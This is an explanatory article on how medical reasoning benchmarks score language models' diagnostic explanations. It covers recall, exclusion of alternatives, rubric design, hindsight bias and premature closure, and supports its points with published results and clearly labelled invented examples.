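DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, had a reasoning recall of 64.2 percent under this rule. It was correct at least once in ten attempts on 48 percent of the cases, but on only 32 percent in a single attempt. For nearly half of the cases, then, the recall score describes an attempt that the evaluators selected because they knew the answer, which a doctor who asks the model once cannot do.

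How much this raises the score depends on how much recall differs between correct and incorrect attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that DeepSeek-R1's correct attempts contained 75 percent of the reference reasons and its incorrect attempts 54 percent. The selection rule would produce a score of about 64 percent, while a single random attempt would average about 61 percent. Averaging over all ten attempts would avoid the problem, and reporting separate scores for correct and incorrect attempts would be even more informative.

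Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between models' accuracy and recall, and they suggest that recall can serve as a proxy for performance. Some of this correlation could come from the rule for choosing attempts. More accurate models have a correct attempt available for more of their cases, and correct attempts may contain more of the reference reasons.

### Trace or written answer

Most of the models in MedR-Bench give their reasoning and answer as one text, so Qiu and colleagues asked every model to summarise its reasoning step by step and scored the summaries. DeepSeek-R1 also produces a separate reasoning trace, which they scored as well. The table gives the scores from early 2025, in percent, for the 957 diagnostic cases when the models had all the test results.

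| Model and text | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95.89 | 98.23 | 83.28 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.20 | 84.02 | 79.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, written reasoning | 97.17 | 95.03 | 78.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trace | 89.73 | 96.31 | 90.79 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 94.33 | 94.94 | 75.42 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 92.80 | 96.84 | 75.11 |

DeepSeek-R1's trace contained 12.5 percentage points more of the reference steps than the reasoning it wrote for the reader, so the trace has less than half as many omissions. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third on written reasoning, but its trace scored higher than any other text in the table.

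Which score to use depends on the purpose. A doctor who sees only the written reasoning needs to know what it leaves out, so 78 percent is the relevant figure. A researcher who wants to know whether the model ever mentioned a finding would learn more from the trace. A comparison between models is fair only if the judge reads the same kind of text from each.

Some models' traces aren't available. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy on MedCaseReasoning, with a correct diagnosis in at least one of ten attempts on 64.5 percent of cases, but it has no recall score because OpenAI didn't provide its full traces.

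### Results so far

All the models in these studies have since been superseded. The table lists the highest recall on each benchmark, excluding DeepSeek-R1's separate trace on MedR-Bench and any models that the researchers trained on the benchmark's own data.

| Published | Benchmark | Best model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MedR-Bench, all test results supplied | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83.3% |
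| May 2025 | MedCaseReasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% |
| December 2025 | MedThink-Bench | MedGemma-27B | 76.9% |
| July 2026 | ClinMM-Bench | GPT-5-medium | 59.9% |
| July 2026 | M3CoTBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% |

On MedR-Bench, the models' statements were mostly correct, but their written reasoning included only 75 to 83 percent of the reference steps. Qiu and colleagues considered the omissions particularly concerning. When the models had to request test results themselves and could do so only once, completeness fell to between 51 and 67 percent.

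The other models tested on MedCaseReasoning scored lower than DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's QwQ-32B recalled 59.0 percent of the reasons, and four smaller models recalled between 32.4 and 49.5 percent.

High recall didn't always go with high accuracy. On MedThink-Bench, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B had the highest recall but answered only 38.4 percent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2 percent, but lower recall than MedGemma-27B. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can answer wrongly after partly valid reasoning, or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

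On ClinMM-Bench, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting came second with an average recall of 0.579, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.535 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.527. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 0.524. These averages mostly reflect radiology, which supplies 679 of the 1,089 cases. Across all 15 models, recall averaged 0.575 in neurology and 0.398 in both dermatology and internal medicine, though the internal medicine figure comes from just 23 cases.

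### Why the benchmarks can't be compared

A change of benchmark can affect a score more than a change of model, so the lower scores further down the table do not show that models became less thorough between March 2025 and July 2026. DeepSeek-R1's trace scored 90.8 percent on MedR-Bench and 64.2 percent on MedCaseReasoning, even though both benchmarks use case reports from the same archive. GPT-5 scored 60 percent on ClinMM-Bench and 48 percent on M3CoTBench, though its settings may have differed.

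Differences between the reference lists are part of the explanation. MedCaseReasoning's lists seem to consist mostly of exclusions, while MedR-Bench's also include supporting evidence and the final diagnosis.

The cases also differ in difficulty. When given all the test results, DeepSeek-R1 correctly diagnosed 90 percent of the patients in MedR-Bench, compared with 32 percent in MedCaseReasoning on a single attempt. Reasoning toward the wrong diagnosis is less likely to include the reasons that distinguish the right one.

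The choice of judge can affect the score as much as the choice of cases. Zhou and colleagues had several large models grade the same set of rationales by Llama-3.3-70B, and the scores were between 0.522 and 0.553. Three small models scored those rationales between 0.704 and 0.891. An evaluator who switched to a small judge to save money could therefore report a large improvement when the model being evaluated had not changed.

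The confidence intervals in these papers don't include this kind of uncertainty. The interval for DeepSeek-R1 on MedCaseReasoning runs from 61.6 to 66.7 percent, and its width mainly reflects the limited number of cases. A different judge or way of dividing the reference could move the score well outside that range. Comparisons are safer between models that the same researchers tested on the same cases, with the same judge and the same kind of text.

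A single average also doesn't show which steps are missing. Wu and colleagues found that models commonly left out either an alternative diagnosis or the findings that count against a common disease. In one case, the small medical model m1-7b-23k diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, in a patient who had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory disorder. The doctors had rejected that infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse when the fever rose. The model's trace didn't include this reason, but the recall score treats it the same as any other missing step.

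## Scoring whether alternatives were ruled out

Overall step recall counts supporting findings and exclusions together, so a score of 50 percent could mean that a model left out some supporting findings or that it never discussed another disease. A separate score for exclusions removes this ambiguity, but the grader has to decide what counts as ruling a disease out. The grader might accept an answer that only names the disease, or might also require a finding that counts against it. Published rubrics differ widely on this.

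### Two scores for one answer

The list for the patient with abscesses in both Bartholin's glands has three steps. Two rule out alternatives (the first lipomas and fibromas, the second a cyst of the canal of Nuck), and one cites the fluid on the scan as support. The three answers below are invented, and all give the correct diagnosis. The separate exclusion score is also invented, since Wu and colleagues report only overall recall.

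| Invented answer | Step recall | Exclusion recall |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives the fluid as evidence for abscesses | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| B: gives the fluid and rejects lipomas and fibromas | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| C: rejects lipomas, fibromas and the cyst, but omits the fluid | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Answer A gives a good reason for its diagnosis but does not mention other kinds of lump. Answers B and C have the same step recall, although B does not rule out a cyst and C rules out every alternative on the list.

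Overall recall is a weighted average of exclusion recall and the recall of the supporting steps. If a list has E exclusions and S supporting steps, then

$$\text{Step recall} = \frac{E}{E+S}\times\text{exclusion recall} + \frac{S}{E+S}\times\text{support recall}$$

For answer A, this is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1, or 33 percent. The weights depend only on the list, so exclusions determine 67 percent of the score here but 38 percent for the woman with the blood clot, whose list has three exclusions among its eight steps.

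Some lists contain no exclusions, like the one for the stroke patient with pneumonia in MedThink-Bench, so exclusion recall is zero divided by zero. Evaluators should leave such cases out and report how many remain, because a score of 0 would penalise the model for omitting exclusions that weren't on the list. Scores from short lists also mean little until evaluators average them over many patients, because a list with two exclusions, for example, allows only 0, 50 or 100 percent.

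Someone also has to label each step as supporting a diagnosis or excluding an alternative, and a single step can do both. Fluid at the glands, for example, supports an abscess and counts against a lipoma, which is a solid lump of fat. A workable rule is to label a step as an exclusion only if it names an alternative and gives a reason against it. Evaluators should apply the rule before they see any model's answers, so that the results can't influence the labels.

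### What counts as ruling out a disease

A grader can require up to four things:

1. The answer names the alternative.
2. It cites a finding against the alternative.
3. That finding does discriminate between the alternative and the leading diagnosis.
4. The answer draws a conclusion: the alternative is rejected, less likely, or still open pending a test.

The invented sentences below, about the same patient, show how an answer can meet some of these requirements without the others.

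| Sentence | Named | Finding cited | Finding discriminates | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The differential includes a lipoma." | yes | no | no | no |
| "A lipoma is unlikely." | yes | no | no | yes |
| "A lipoma is unlikely because she has a swelling." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Lipomas are solid, but the scan shows fluid." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "A lipoma is unlikely because lipomas are solid and the scan shows fluid." | yes | yes | yes | yes |

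The swelling is not evidence against a lipoma, because a lipoma would also cause swelling. A grader who only checks for the word "because" would still accept the swelling as a reason to rule out a lipoma.

By this standard, the published exclusions for this patient are incomplete. The one about lipomas and fibromas describes what such lumps are usually like but omits the finding that this patient's lumps contain fluid. The one about the cyst refers to imaging without describing what the images showed. A model that repeated both statements would still have an exclusion recall of 100 percent. Doctors writing for other doctors can leave such things out, so evaluators who want all four elements would need to add them to the reference or a rubric.

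Checking whether a finding distinguishes one diagnosis from another takes medical knowledge as well as careful reading. Two conversations from *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) show why this is hard to grade. *ClinDEF* tested 15 language models as doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. Five other language models graded each conversation on a 100-point rubric, which gives 10 points for the differential diagnosis. Each item's final score was the average of the grades left after dropping the highest and lowest.

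In one conversation, the patient had light-brown patches on the skin and a swollen eyelid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed nephrotic syndrome (a kidney disorder) and an underactive thyroid as possible causes of the swelling, and noted that these can make both eyelids swell. It then asked whether one eyelid or both were swollen. Only one was, so it judged these causes unlikely. This exclusion meets all four requirements. The model then correctly diagnosed neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder.

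In the other conversation, a parent described a child who was irritable and sweated heavily from the head at night. Meta's Llama-4-Scout considered tuberculosis, an overactive thyroid and calcium deficiency. It ordered a blood calcium test and judged calcium deficiency less likely when the result was normal. After further tests, it diagnosed a disorder of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating.

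The child had rickets, a softening of growing bones that usually comes from a lack of vitamin D or calcium. The model never named rickets, but it named a closely related alternative, cited a finding and drew a conclusion. The finding was a normal calcium level, which is weak evidence against rickets because the body can keep blood calcium normal by taking calcium from the bones.

Both conversations received 8 out of 10 for the differential. Llama-4-Scout's low grades were for the chain of evidence (5 out of 20) and the diagnosis (10 out of 30). Someone who looked only at the differential score would think the two models had ruled out alternatives equally well.

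### When an alternative should stay open

Rejecting a disease too firmly is also a mistake. Until a CT scan showed her aorta, the correct conclusion for the woman with the blood clot was that aortic dissection remained possible. When an alternative is still open like this, the grader should accept an answer that names the missing information and the test that would supply it, in place of a finding against the disease. Otherwise, a model would score higher by inventing a reason to reject the disease than by stating that it had none.

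*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes this kind of statement in a separate scale for uncertainty. A response reaches the middle level, 3 out of 5, if it names the source of the uncertainty, for example by saying that the doctor cannot exclude something without a chest X-ray. Higher scores require confidence in proportion to the evidence. Responses that express false certainty about an ambiguous case get the lowest score.

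Tang and colleagues likewise cap the uncertainty score at 3 or 4 out of 10 for answers that use absolute language such as "it's definitely not cancer". The 15 models averaged between 2.0 and 4.0 on this item, which Tang and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The test probably contributed to these low scores because it gave the models little opportunity to earn full marks. Its instructions required each model to finish with a single, specific disease name. The rubric also caps the score at 3 if there is no record that the model explained the risks to the patient, but the models could only ask questions, request examinations and tests, or give a diagnosis.

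### What earns and loses points

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 19 models in simulated online consultations, from the first question to treatment and follow-up. Each model had to explain the diagnoses on its list, and an LLM judge graded the explanations. The table compares the benchmark's item on negative evidence with the rubrics of Tang and colleagues and of Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo. It also includes the Revised-IDEA, the scale for doctors' notes that Brodeur and colleagues applied to a language model.

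| Instrument | What earns full marks | What earns the lowest marks |
|---|---|---|
| Revised-IDEA, alternatives (2 points) | Two pieces of evidence about an alternative, even if there is only one | No explanation of any alternative |
| ClinDEF, differential (10 points) | At least three reasonable diagnoses, including deadly but treatable ones, ranked by probability, with evidence for or against each | Missing the most dangerous diagnosis for the symptoms |
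| MedConsultBench, negative evidence (1 point) | Correct use of negative findings to rule out alternatives | Ignoring relevant negative findings |
| Proposed 2026 rubric, differential (1 to 5) | A differential of suitable breadth, in order of priority, with explicit discriminating findings and attention to dangerous look-alikes | Missing a critical diagnosis or dangerous look-alike despite the available evidence |

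The Revised-IDEA is the easiest of these to satisfy. That may be reasonable for a busy trainee's admission note, but it makes the scale poor for comparing strong language models. OpenAI's o1-preview already got a perfect total on nearly all its responses, so a better model could hardly score higher. Explaining alternatives also earns only 2 of the 10 points, so the total depends mostly on other things.

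ClinDEF requires more diseases, but most of its points are for naming them. A list of three diagnoses can earn 8 points even if the model doesn't rank them or doesn't adequately justify excluding them. Only the last 2 points depend on the quality of the ranking and the reasons for exclusion. GPT-5-mini had the highest average score for the differential, 8.1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 8.0. These averages are about what a list with inadequate reasons can earn. It's also unclear from the rubric whether the final diagnosis counts as one of the three. If it does, two alternatives would be enough.

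In ClinDEF, a model gets 0 for the differential if it doesn't consider the most dangerous explanation for a symptom, such as bleeding around the brain in a patient with a headache. Missing a must-not-miss disease also limits the final diagnosis score to 17 out of 30. The model therefore loses at least 23 of the 100 points, even if its diagnosis is correct.

The written levels conflict on this point, however. One level gives 6 points to an answer that has only two diagnoses and omits a critical disease, but another rule gives 0 if the omitted disease is the most dangerous one. No level covers an answer with two alternatives that include the critical disease. Judges have to resolve these cases themselves. In one published conversation, Qwen3-8B considered heart failure, coronary artery disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, pleurisy and pneumonia in a patient with shortness of breath,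 and scored 0 for the differential. The rule on dangerous diseases may explain the zero, since the model named more than three possibilities.

Even so, the differential score measures something that accuracy doesn't. Llama-4-Maverick diagnosed more of the ClinDEF cases correctly than Qwen3-Next-80B (69.5 percent versus 57.9 percent), but its differentials scored lower on average (5.7 versus 7.4).

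In MedConsultBench, the judge grades each explanation 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: use of negative evidence, coverage of positive findings, plausibility of causes and timing, and expression of uncertainty. The reasoning score is the average of the four grades, so an explanation that ignores every negative finding can still score 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort 0.75 and Qwen3-32B 0.65, but these averages don't show how well any of the models used negative evidence.

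Qiao and colleagues define another measure that does isolate it, called negative evidence utilization:

$$\text{NEU} = \frac{\text{relevant pairs that the model uses correctly}}{\text{all relevant pairs of a diagnosis and a negative finding}}$$

Clinicians decide in advance which negative findings count against which diagnoses. For the woman with the blood clot, they might list five pairs of a finding and a diagnosis: the missing fever and clear X-ray against pneumonia, the normal electrocardiogram and normal blood tests against a heart attack, and the intact aorta against dissection. A model that used only the missing fever and the intact aorta would score 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. If it mentioned that she had no fever but didn't use this as evidence against pneumonia, the pair wouldn't count.

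This is close to exclusion recall, but it uses smaller units and explicitly checks that the model used the finding correctly. It covers only negative findings, meaning absent or normal ones, so it misses cases where something the patient does have makes a disease unlikely. For example, the fluid in the Bartholin's glands counts against a lipoma, and a salmon-coloured rash counted against Rocky Mountain spotted fever in the patient with Still's disease.

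The rubric proposed by Jiang and colleagues is the only one in the table that explicitly requires discriminating findings at its top level. It also gives full credit for completeness to a clinically defensible equivalent of a reference step, so a doctor's unusual but sound reason against a heart attack could count. However, a score of 4 out of 5 for the differential explicitly requires only that the response prioritise it well and consider the important alternatives. Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores, or whether the scores measure what they should.

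### When exclusion disappears into a broader grade

Some studies assess how models handle alternatives but don't publish a score for it. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 712 psychiatric records. Its main scores measure only whether the model chose the correct broad category, such as mood disorders, and the correct disorder within it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max chose the right category in 83.2 percent of cases and the right disorder in 52.7 percent. Related disorders share many symptoms, so telling them apart depends heavily on findings that count against one or the other.

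Twelve psychiatrists reviewed 360 incorrect answers, 20 from each model. They classified 25 percent of the errors as wrong inferences, 22 percent as failures of identification and 21 percent as omitted symptoms. Sun and colleagues also describe incomplete analysis of the candidate disorders and an inability to distinguish between them. Weak exclusion could contribute to any of the three categories, so the percentages don't show how common it was. The psychiatrists also reviewed only wrong answers, so they couldn't find correct diagnoses given without ruling out any alternatives.

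Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, score the differential separately from the coherence of the reasoning, the quality of the final conclusion, factual grounding, safety and several other criteria. They had language models write second opinions on 300 difficult published cases. Each model played several specialists, who then agreed on a joint report. Physicians rated reports on 110 of the cases to calibrate an LLM judge, which then graded 3,040 reports on the remaining 190.

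Scoring exclusion separately matters because an overall average can rise for reasons unrelated to exclusion. When Bokov and colleagues gave the models a fixed structure for their reasoning, the average improved for seven of the eight models, but the clearest gain was in plans for managing the patient, from 2.436 to 2.740. The higher average may not mean that the models got better at ruling out alternatives.

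### A matching list is not an exclusion

It takes less work to compare the diseases on the model's list with those on a reference list. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22 models that can read both text and images. Its benchmark, DermCase, contains 6,354 skin cases from published reports. A language model extracts the differential from each answer and from the reference, and the evaluators measure how much the two lists overlap.

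Recall and precision here count diseases instead of reasoning steps, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Doctors use different names for the same disease, such as tinea corporis and ringworm, so Liu and colleagues compare the names by meaning. They use DermLIP, a model trained on over a million pairs of skin images and texts, to convert each name into a list of numbers. Names with similar meanings should get similar numbers. In their tests, this method matched dermatologists' judgments better than conventional measures of text similarity did.

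But even perfect matching would only show that the model had named the alternatives. Suppose the reference differential for the Bartholin's patient is a lipoma, a fibroma and a cyst of the canal of Nuck. An invented answer D lists all three without giving reasons. Answer E lists only the lipoma and fibroma, and rejects them because they are solid and the scan shows fluid.

| Invented answer | Precision | Recall of the list | F1 | Exclusion recall |
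|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: names all three, no reasons | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 of 2 |
| E: rejects two with a sound reason | 100% | 67% | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |

Answer D scores highest on overlap even though it rules out nothing. List overlap can still be useful for checking whether a model named an alternative, which it must do before it can give a reason against it. Liu and colleagues use both list overlap and a rubric that grades the models' reasoning.

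Wu and colleagues made a similar distinction when they selected case reports. They used a prompt to grade how transparent each report's reasoning was. A report that lists alternatives without explaining why scores 2 out of 5, which is too low for inclusion in the test set.

### Long lists

Any score for considering alternatives creates an incentive to name more of them. A doctor may learn less from a list of fifteen diseases than from a list of four, and the longer list could lead to unnecessary tests. ClinDEF does not limit the number of diagnoses, although it gives low marks to a clearly unreasonable differential. Exclusion recall has no limit either, so it rewards guessing widely, as overall recall does.

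When lists are compared, scoring precision discourages this. On DermCase, Google's MedGemma-27B had the highest recall, 0.61, but a precision of only 0.37. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, had the highest precision, 0.75, but recalled only 0.18 of the reference diseases. MedGemma-27B had the higher F1 score of the two, 0.44 compared with 0.28. But as with reasoning steps, precision also penalises sensible alternatives that the case report doesn't include.

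MedConsultBench discourages padding in another way, by averaging the reasoning score over all the diagnoses a model lists. A model with two perfectly explained diagnoses would score 1. If it added two more with explanations worth 0.25 each, its score would fall to 0.63. The drop depends only on how well the model explains the extra diseases, not on whether they are on a reference list. However, this averaging could discourage a model from mentioning a dangerous but unlikely disease that it can explain only briefly.

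The proposed rubric uses the phrase "breadth-appropriate" instead of setting a number of diagnoses. A separate efficiency item gives lower scores for irrelevant or repetitive text, but raters shouldn't deduct points there for explanation that clarifies discriminating evidence or safety. This seems the fairest of these approaches, but it depends on raters agreeing on how broad a differential should be, and nobody has yet measured whether they do.

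### Cases that need no differential

Under ClinDEF's rubric, a model that names only one possible diagnosis can get at most 5 points for its differential, however strong the evidence is. But some diagnoses are clear enough that discussing three other diseases would add little. By the end of its conversation about neurofibromatosis, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had found three of the formal criteria for the disease, and two are enough for a diagnosis. An answer that listed only those criteria would be hard to fault medically.

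One solution is to choose cases where ruling out alternatives matters, as the filters for MedCaseReasoning did. Requiring its exclusion steps is therefore reasonable, but a model's score on them doesn't show how much the model should write about a patient with a straightforward illness.

Another solution is to mark an item as not applicable. Jiang and colleagues allow this for several parts of their rubric, such as causal reasoning when the case calls for no causal explanation and the response offers none. A response that omits something the task required gets a low score instead. They describe no such exemption for the differential item, but they do call for a scoring key for each case that lists the acceptable alternatives and dangerous look-alikes. An expert who thinks a case needs no alternatives could write a key that requires none.

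Evaluators should decide whether a case requires ruling out alternatives before anyone sees the models' answers. A case can look obvious to an evaluator who knows the diagnosis, and an answer may still need a sentence ruling out a must-not-miss disease even if all the findings point to something milder.

### Judging by the outcome

A differential can be sensible when a doctor makes it and still turn out to be wrong. For example, before any imaging, a doctor might reasonably rank pneumonia above pulmonary embolism in a patient with chest pain, fever and a cough. If a later scan shows a clot, a grader who knows the result might mark the doctor down for that ranking.

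Jiang and colleagues say that raters should use only the information available at the stated decision point and shouldn't penalise a defensible differential just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't at the top. The same principle limits which diagnoses a model can be credited with excluding. For the woman with the blood clot, "dissection is still possible" deserves credit before the CT scan and "the scan shows an intact aorta" deserves credit after it, so a grader would need to score the two moments separately.

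ClinDEF and MedConsultBench give their judges the correct diagnosis along with the model's reasoning. This makes the final answer easier to check but could influence the grade for the differential, in a direction that is hard to predict. The judges knew that the irritable child had rickets, yet they gave Llama-4-Scout 8 out of 10 for a differential that never included rickets.

Hiding the diagnosis from the judge would reduce hindsight bias but make some errors harder to find. A judge who didn't know about the rickets might accept the normal calcium result as a good reason to move on. One judge could grade the differential without knowing the diagnosis, and a second could then use the diagnosis to check whether the model had rejected the true disease, and on what evidence.

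## Why a correct diagnosis can come without exclusions

A model that names the right disease but has an exclusion recall of zero may never have tested the alternatives, or it may have tested them and left this out of its text. The score is the same either way. To find out which happened, researchers have to change part of the input, such as a finding or the list of possible answers, and see how the model responds.

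### Betting on the likeliest disease

Suppose three diseases, A, B and C, could explain a patient's symptoms. Their probabilities before any further evidence, called priors, are 60, 30 and 10 percent. A model answers "A" and cites several findings that the patient really has, but each is equally common in all three diseases. If such a finding occurs in a share p of patients with each disease, then

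$$P(A \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{0.6p}{0.6p + 0.3p + 0.1p} = 0.6$$

The p cancels out, so the probability of A stays at 60 percent however many findings of this kind the model adds. By answering A, the model would be correct for 60 percent of such patients without having excluded any other diagnosis.

Now add a discriminating finding that occurs in 80 percent of patients with A and 10 percent of patients with B or C:

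$$P(A \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.48}{0.52} \approx 0.92$$

B falls to about 6 percent and C to 2 percent. The answer is still A and gets the same mark for accuracy, but its chance of being wrong has dropped from 40 to 8 percent.

Looking for the discriminating finding pays off when the patient turns out not to have it. Out of 100 such patients, the numbers would be:

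| | Patients | With A | With B | With C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 52 | 48 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Finding absent | 48 | 12 | 27 | 9 | B |

A model that checks for the finding gets 75 patients right (48 plus 27), and a model that always answers A gets 60. The two models differ only on the 48 patients without the finding. They would score the same on a test set of typical patients.

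Base rates can't explain all of the correct diagnoses, though. MedR-Bench includes many rare diseases, so a model that just named the most common disease would have done badly, yet DeepSeek-R1 got most of the cases right.

### Collecting evidence about one disease

Pseudodiagnosticity is psychologists' term for gathering evidence about one hypothesis without asking how likely that evidence would be under the others. In *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (1981), Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues gave students an invented problem about a pot found under the sea. The pot had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and it came from one of two islands that had registered about the same number of pots. Stickers hid the percentage of each island's pots that had each feature, and students could peel off two.

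| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who uncovers both figures for Coral Island learns that most of its pots have wide mouths and curved handles, which seems to support Coral. But both features are more common on Shell Island, which the student can see only by uncovering figures for the same feature on both islands. On the fourth problem, 67 percent of the students who were told only whether their answers were right still picked figures that couldn't be compared, and all of them named an island anyway. Doherty and colleagues had seen the same tendency in 1979, and later in advanced medical students.

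The neglect seems to be worst when the favoured hypothesis is already well supported. Ofir (1988), in *Pseudodiagnosticity in judgment under uncertainty*, found that people ignored how common a finding was under the alternative when their own hypothesis had a high prior and usually produced the finding. They did use this information when the prior was low. People would therefore be expected to skip the comparison for Disease A, which has a prior of 60 percent, though skipping it usually does no harm in such cases.

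Some researchers dispute that the students were reasoning badly. In the standard version of the task, participants get one percentage and may ask for one more. They usually ask for a second figure about the same hypothesis. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) argue in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* that this choice largely fits an optimal search for the truth. Someone who doesn't know how often disease B causes a cough can still guess roughly, so learning that disease A nearly always causes a second symptom may be useful. Crupi and colleagues add that their analysis doesn't show that people generally judge diagnostic value well.

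This objection is weaker for a model with the full record and a broad knowledge of medicine. It can compare every finding with every disease on its list, so it doesn't have to choose between two figures. But these experiments tested people, so at most they suggest checking whether a model's text lists many findings in favour of one disease and makes few comparisons. The medical students in Staal and colleagues' study showed this pattern, marking data as raising a probability far more often than as lowering one.

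The wording of the task may matter too. In *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996), people chose evidence that distinguished between hypotheses when the task was highly structured and worthless evidence when it wasn't. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) cites earlier research suggesting that people compare hypotheses more readily when choosing between two courses of action. If models behave similarly, a model might be more likely to rule out aortic dissection when asked whether blood thinners are safe for the woman with the clot than when asked for her diagnosis.

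### Recognising the case

A doctor who sees a band of blisters on one side of a patient's chest may think of shingles immediately, without considering other rashes. A model might also go straight from a striking pattern to a diagnosis, or it might have seen the same case during training.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, give an example that looks like recognition. They asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug, and its reasoning was still about the acute illness.

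They made similar changes to many multiple-choice medical questions. Some changed the patient's age or sex, some reversed the severity of a condition, and some turned a finding into its opposite, such as "reports fever" into "does not report fever". Across 11 open models, the new detail appeared in the reasoning in only 10.5 percent of cases. In 72.9 percent, it didn't appear and the answer stayed the same. A second check, which used a language model to judge meaning instead of matching words, put this figure at 74.3 percent.

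It was usually reasonable for the models to keep their answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the changed questions and found no case in which both thought the correct answer had clearly changed. The failure to mention the new detail is more concerning, because the absence of fever can't count against pneumonia in an explanation that leaves it out. However, most of the models were small, and stronger ones may overlook fewer details.

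Bedi and colleagues took questions from MedQA, a set written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), who describe this earlier study in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching. It could also come partly from models avoiding "none" options, which are seldom correct in ordinary exams.

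Recognition is often a good way to reach a diagnosis, but Agha and colleagues warn that a model relying on it can fail without warning when a patient is atypical or data are missing. The clearest test is a pair of cases that differ only in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists one such benchmark, MamaBench, which covers a single specialty. Rewording a case without changing its medical content would help to distinguish a model that had memorised the text, which might fail on the new wording, from one that had learned the pattern, which should still succeed.

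### Choosing the best of what is offered

A model can also compare all the options without testing any of them. Suppose the patient has the discriminating finding, but disease A is missing from the list of answers. B has a probability of about 6 percent and C about 2 percent, so both are poor answers. A model that only looks for the best match will still choose B, because it is three times as likely as C.

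Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, created this situation with 500 MedQA questions. They left half intact and removed the correct option from the other half, leaving four wrong ones. The prompt didn't tell the five models which questions had changed, but it allowed them to abstain if no option was appropriate. A second version told them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

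| Model | Chose a wrong option, ordinary prompt | Chose a wrong option, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The results were similar on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools, where the models chose an option in 53 to 82 percent of cases. The researchers ran these tests between November 2025 and April 2026, and all five models now have successors.

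A model that checked each option against the patient's findings and required a good fit should have abstained much more often. But the experiment can't show that the models never noticed the poor fit, because exam questions almost always have an answer, and a model may choose the least bad option even when it has information against all four. Also, some MedQA questions ask about treatment, and removing the best treatment can leave another that a doctor might accept.

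The cautious prompt helps to separate these possibilities because it contained no medical information but still reduced the average rate of wrong choices from about 70 to 48 percent. Many of the original choices must therefore have depended on how sure the model had to be before answering. The models other than Grok 3 lost an average of only one percentage point on the intact questions, so they weren't abstaining at random. The remaining 48 percent could reflect a failure to see that no option fitted or a continued preference for answering.

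### What training and prompts reward

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing more than admitting uncertainty. They also cite evidence that training with this kind of scoring makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is correct. One of their examples is premature closure in clinical reasoning, or settling on a conclusion too early. They offer this as a way to analyse failures and don't claim to have found a single cause.

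Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. Answering "A" from the 60 percent prior alone then earns 0.6 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 2 points, the same guess earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and abstaining is better. Once the model has the discriminating finding, answering earns about 0.77 points on average, so this scoring rewards looking for it.

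Even a reward for accuracy alone encourages some testing of alternatives, because the model that checked got 75 patients right instead of 60. But checking increases the reward only when it changes the answer. For the patients who have the finding, an answer of just "A" scores the same as one that also rejects B and C with good reasons. A model gains nothing under either scoring rule by writing the exclusion down.

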